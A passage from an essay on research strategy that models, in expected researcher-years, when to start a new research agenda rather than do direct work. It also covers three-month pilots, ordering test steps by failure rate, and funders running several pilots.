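The inequality already includes the later researchers, but it doesn't account for their freedom to leave. Suppose the average g of 0.2 comes from an even chance of 0.8 or −0.4. If everyone leaves a bad agenda after one year, the first case yields 3.8 researcher-years instead of 2.2. But people may stay because they have built careers on the agenda and still get publishable results. A funder can make leaving easier by setting a date to review the agenda and promising to pay people while they look for other work.

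### Direct work that starts an agenda

Some projects serve both purposes. A researcher who solves one small problem and shows that there are many others like it has done direct work and written much of an agenda. Cotton-Barratt thinks direct work is not usually a very effective way to grow a movement, but can become the most effective way when the movement has too little direct work to show.

Suppose such a project produces 70% as much direct work as an ordinary one and has half the usual chance of starting an agenda. With the other inputs from the first case, she gets 1.3 researcher-years from the direct work and 1.1 from the agenda, for a total of 2.4. That is slightly more than either option alone, and she still has the direct work if nobody follows her. Apollo Research began similarly, since Hobbhahn ran experiments on deceptive AI while he developed its agenda.

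Combining the two options is worse than choosing either one if they interfere with each other. An experiment that impresses newcomers may not be the most important one, and a researcher who has to meet a project's deadlines may never find time to write down the general problem.

### A three-month pilot

She can also find out more about s before giving up the full two years. Suppose the first three months serve as a pilot. If the agenda would eventually succeed, the pilot goes well 80% of the time, and if it would fail, the pilot still goes well 30% of the time. The chance of a good result is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40%. After a good result, the chance that the agenda succeeds doubles to 40%. After a bad one it drops to about 7%, and she should spend the remaining 21 months on direct work, of which she can expect to finish 1.57 years before the deadline. A successful agenda adds 11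 researcher-years, so the plan is worth

0.4 × 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 1.57 = 1.76 + 0.94 = 2.7 researcher-years

Committing to the agenda from the start is worth 2.2 researcher-years, so the pilot adds half a researcher-year. Even if none of the pilot's work were useful for the agenda, and the pilot so delayed the agenda by three months, it would still add about 0.3.

The pilot is most valuable when the choice is close. With slow growth, committing to the agenda is worth 1.7 and direct work 1.8, but starting with a pilot is worth 2.3. In the neglected case, the pilot adds nothing, because even with a 7% chance of success, the agenda would be worth more than the remaining direct work. In the near-deadline case, starting with a pilot is worth slightly less than going straight to direct work.

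The pilot's value also depends on how informative it is. If it went well for 60% of agendas that would succeed and 40% of those that would fail, it would add almost nothing. A pilot that perfectly distinguished the two groups would add about 1.3 researcher-years.

Trying an idea seems to reveal things that reading about it does not. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas about language models, some from human experts and some from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older AI model. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas higher before the experiments. Afterwards, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the measure, while the human ideas kept nearly the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. In most cases the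 scores before and after were only weakly correlated. Different reviewers gave the two sets of scores, so some of this may be ordinary disagreement. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, each trial cost about $2,700 in pay, far less than two years of a researcher's salary.

However, these trials tested single ideas narrow enough to carry out within three months. An agenda can fail even if its first project works, for instance because no further project follows from it. Three months may also be too little time to judge an agenda's author, who must be able to work independently. Employers told MATS that projects of this length are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Some employers suggested four-week trials instead, but only to find out who would work well in their own organisation.

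A pilot should therefore test whatever is most likely to stop other people from joining. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on planning uncertain projects, recommends starting with the steps that provide the most information per unit of time. If a step has a probability p of succeeding and takes time t, its failure rate is −ln(p) / t, and the steps with the highest rates should come first. Suppose the agenda needs three things, with these chances and times:

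| Step | Chance of success | Time | Failure rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the problem into separate tasks | 50% | 1 month | 0.69 |
| Have an outsider make progress on one task | 50% | 1.5 months | 0.46 |
| Find a funder who would pay for more | 80% | 0.5 months | 0.45 |

Multiplying the chances gives the original s of 0.2, and the steps take three months in total. If the problem can't be divided, she learns this after one month and saves the other two. An author who enjoys writing may be tempted to spend the three months polishing an introduction, which would test none of these steps.

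The essay also suggests building a prototype that replaces one difficult part with an easy substitute. An agenda's author could give the outsider far more help than later recruits would get. If the outsider still makes no progress, the agenda will probably fail. Success would show only that the task is possible with a good mentor, so the author should try again with less help before expecting thirty people to do it.

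She may not need even three months at first. 80,000 Hours recommends starting with a few hours of reading and conversations, then doing a project of one to four weeks, before committing two months or more. She could send a two-page list of problems to five people who might work on them and ask which one they would start on. If none of them can name one, she will have learned something about s within a week.

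A funder could run ten pilots and then fully support the four that go well. This would take 9.5 researcher-years and yield about 17.6, or 1.8 for each year spent, compared with 1.1 if the funder fully supported all ten from the start. The calculation assumes that the ten agendas are equally promising and do not compete for the same recruits, and that the funder stops funding the other six.
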